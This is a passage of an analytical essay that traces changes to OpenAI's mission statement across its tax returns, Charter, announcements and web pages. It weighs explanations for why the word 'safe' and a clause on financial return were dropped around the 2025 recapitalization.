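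| March 2019 | Announcement of the capped-profit company | The same, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" | Yes, as the main means |
| Capped-profit years | Earlier version of the structure page | To build AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity" | Yes |
| Undated | Homepage | "Building safe and beneficial AGI is our mission" | Yes |
| December 2024 | Post on changing the structure | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No |
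| October 2025 | Announcement of the recapitalization | The same | No |

OpenAI therefore first dropped "safe" from its main mission sentence in 2018. The mission sentence in its tax return gained "safely" only in 2022 and kept it for a while.

OpenAI also used the two forms side by side. On the homepage that Lapa Ninja preserved, "Building safe and beneficial AGI is our mission" appears shortly before the statement that the mission is to ensure AGI benefits everyone. Whoever wrote the page seems to have seen no conflict between the two, which supports OpenAI's position that safety is part of the mission whether or not the statement uses the word.

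OpenAI's structure page is better evidence for the critics. Its earlier version called for AGI that is safe, and its current version has only the short sentence. The mission statement on the tax form changed in a similar way, and the page describes the structure that OpenAI changed in October 2025. It is not clear when OpenAI changed the page's wording.

"Safely" has also disappeared from OpenAI's founding announcement. In the version now on the company's site, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". On launch day, the sentence ended "as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website a day later. Readers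 of the 2026 coverage who assumed that "safely" went back to OpenAI's founding were therefore partly right.

This edit may mean little. The phrase "as is possible safely" is clumsy, and someone may have tidied it up within days. "Safely" also served a different purpose there, limiting how widely OpenAI would spread AI. The edit left "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the opening paragraph, where it remains.

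### Years of two missions

OpenAI reported the Charter to the IRS without adopting its mission sentence. According to the data at Siviq, the first achievement listed in the 2018 return's accomplishments narrative is the release of the Charter, "detailing the principles it uses to execute our mission". This wording closely follows OpenAI's own introduction to the Charter, so whoever wrote it probably had the document or a summary at hand. But the mission statement in that return kept its old wording, except that it dropped the sentence about openness.

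The short form was already available eight months before Clark signed the 2018 return. Net Literacy (2019), a small US nonprofit, has the 13-word sentence, without the definition, on a page dated 6 March 2019.

OpenAI then edited the mission line for 2020, 2021 and 2022 without using its official sentence. The 2021 edit is the oddest, because someone reworded the mission itself and kept parts of the old paragraph when the short, well-known official statement would have been enough. In the six returns for 2018 to 2023, all signed after the Charter came out, OpenAI gave the IRS a different mission from the one it gave the public.

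The mission statements in earlier returns may also have differed from the nonprofit's legal purpose. *An Open Letter*, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain addressed to the attorneys general in April 2025, quotes OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation. The Articles gave the nonprofit's purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and included a clause against advancing "the private gain of any person". If the new name was the only change to the governing documents since the previous filing, as OpenAI reported, the Articles already contained the short sentence when Altman signed the long version in November 2024.

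In that case, the 2024 mission line was the first in years to match the nonprofit's legal purpose. The IRS asks for the mission that the board has adopted, so the single sentence is probably a better answer to the form's question than the paragraph it replaced.

### Twenty days after the recapitalization

Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, 20 days after the recapitalization and the change of name. OpenAI was already using the single sentence in public in 2024, but it probably decided to put it on the tax form in 2025, since the return Altman signed in November 2024 had the old text.

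Besides the renamed scholars programme, two other details suggest that someone was revising the return in those last 20 days. The web address is openai.com/foundation, which fits the new name. In the accomplishments narrative, OpenAI wrote that the organisation is "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would make the foundation its own governing body, so someone evidently added "Foundation" after "OpenAI" without rereading the sentence.

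The mission line, a few lines above, still begins with "OpenAI" alone. It may have been in the draft before the name changed, but more likely someone pasted in the standard sentence, which has always begun that way.

### What OpenAI has said about the wording

OpenAI is not known to have explained the edit to its tax return. Its fullest account of its mission wording is its post of 27 December 2024 about why it wanted a new structure. OpenAI described the old goal, including the clause on financial return, as belonging to its early days as a research lab. In a passage about 2019, it wrote that it had "rephrased" the mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The post does not mention Form 990.

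That account fits the Charter and the 2019 announcement but not the Form 990 filings. Even if OpenAI rephrased its mission in 2019, it kept the earlier commitment on financial return in those filings for years afterwards.

Gioino presented the "rephrased" passage in *Fortune* as OpenAI's explanation of the changes, but the passage cannot explain an edit that Altman signed almost 11 months later. Ebrahim used a sentence from the same post, about advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact", to show that OpenAI continues to mention safety. By February 2026 the post was more than a year old. Both were fair to include OpenAI's side, but neither had its response to the edit itself.

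The October 2025 statements do not mention a change of wording either. Taylor said the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that both the business and the foundation would advance it. On its structure page, OpenAI now writes that it was founded in 2015, gives the short sentence as its mission, and adds that this mission "continues to guide everything we do". A reader would assume that the sentence dates from 2015. OpenAI is not known to have replied to the February 2026 coverage. Its lawyers later argued in the Musk trial that the mission had not changed, but they were not talking about the tax form.

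### Four explanations

**Alignment with the Charter.** OpenAI may have wanted its return to match its public mission. That would explain why the official sentence replaced the whole paragraph, including the harmless parts. It doesn't explain why OpenAI made the change in 2025, since it had revised the mission line in four earlier returns after the Charter came out without using the Charter's sentence in any of them.

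One possible explanation is that lawyers shortened the mission statement to fit the recapitalization. If so, the change should appear in the first return signed after the deal, and the charity and the company should use the same wording. Both are true. OpenAI had planned since December 2024 to make "the OpenAI mission" the public benefit of the new corporation, and it now tells the public that the foundation and the company "have the same mission". Altman signed the return 20 days after the deal. If it had kept the old paragraph, the charity would have been telling the IRS that its mission was to build general-purpose AI free of any need for financial return, while the company it controlled was raising money from ordinary shareholders. A lawyer checking the return against the deal would have wanted to fix that.

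No available document shows that a lawyer revised the mission statement for the 2024 return. If Not For Private Gain quoted the Articles correctly, the wording was already there and wasn't new legal drafting. The recapitalization is a good explanation of why someone looked at the mission statement again.

**A new review process and independent directors.** An audit committee of independent directors reviewed the 2024 return. But independent directors were not new, since OpenAI had reported six out of eight for 2018. Most of the directors were not new by the time of the review either. The board grew from three to nine during 2024 and was probably complete when Altman signed the long text that November. Pay figures in the 2024 return suggest that Kolter joined last. He received $53,494, while D'Angelo, who served all year, received $140,000. If both were paid at the same rate, Kolter joined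 in about August.

Careful reviewers would probably also have caught other mistakes, but the return the directors approved describes the foundation as governing itself and gives conflicting answers about a joint venture policy. The directors may have approved the new sentence, but there is little reason to think their arrival caused it.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI deliberately dropped its promises on safety and investors. If it did, we would expect the same promises to disappear elsewhere, and some did. The structure page no longer included "safe", and the narrative in the previous return already no longer referred to "uncompromised principles of safety". But OpenAI still writes on its About page that it is building "safe and beneficial AGI", and it added safety material to the 2024 narrative.

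The recapitalization had just removed the caps on what investors could earn, so anyone who read the old mission statement in November 2025 would have noticed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Whoever replaced the paragraph probably knew that clause had to be removed. Nothing in the recapitalization made "safe" or "safely" untrue, so there was no similar pressure to remove them.

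These explanations can be true together. Most likely, the recapitalization led someone to reread the mission statement, see that the financial clause no longer fit, and replace the whole paragraph with the standard sentence. That would have removed the safety wording too, perhaps without much thought.

Even with that explanation, critics have one good point. At least three of OpenAI's other mission statements included "safe": the 2019 announcement, the earlier structure page and the old homepage. The 2019 version, which ended with "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", would have served just as well as a standard sentence, but the people who prepared and approved the return used the version without that phrase.
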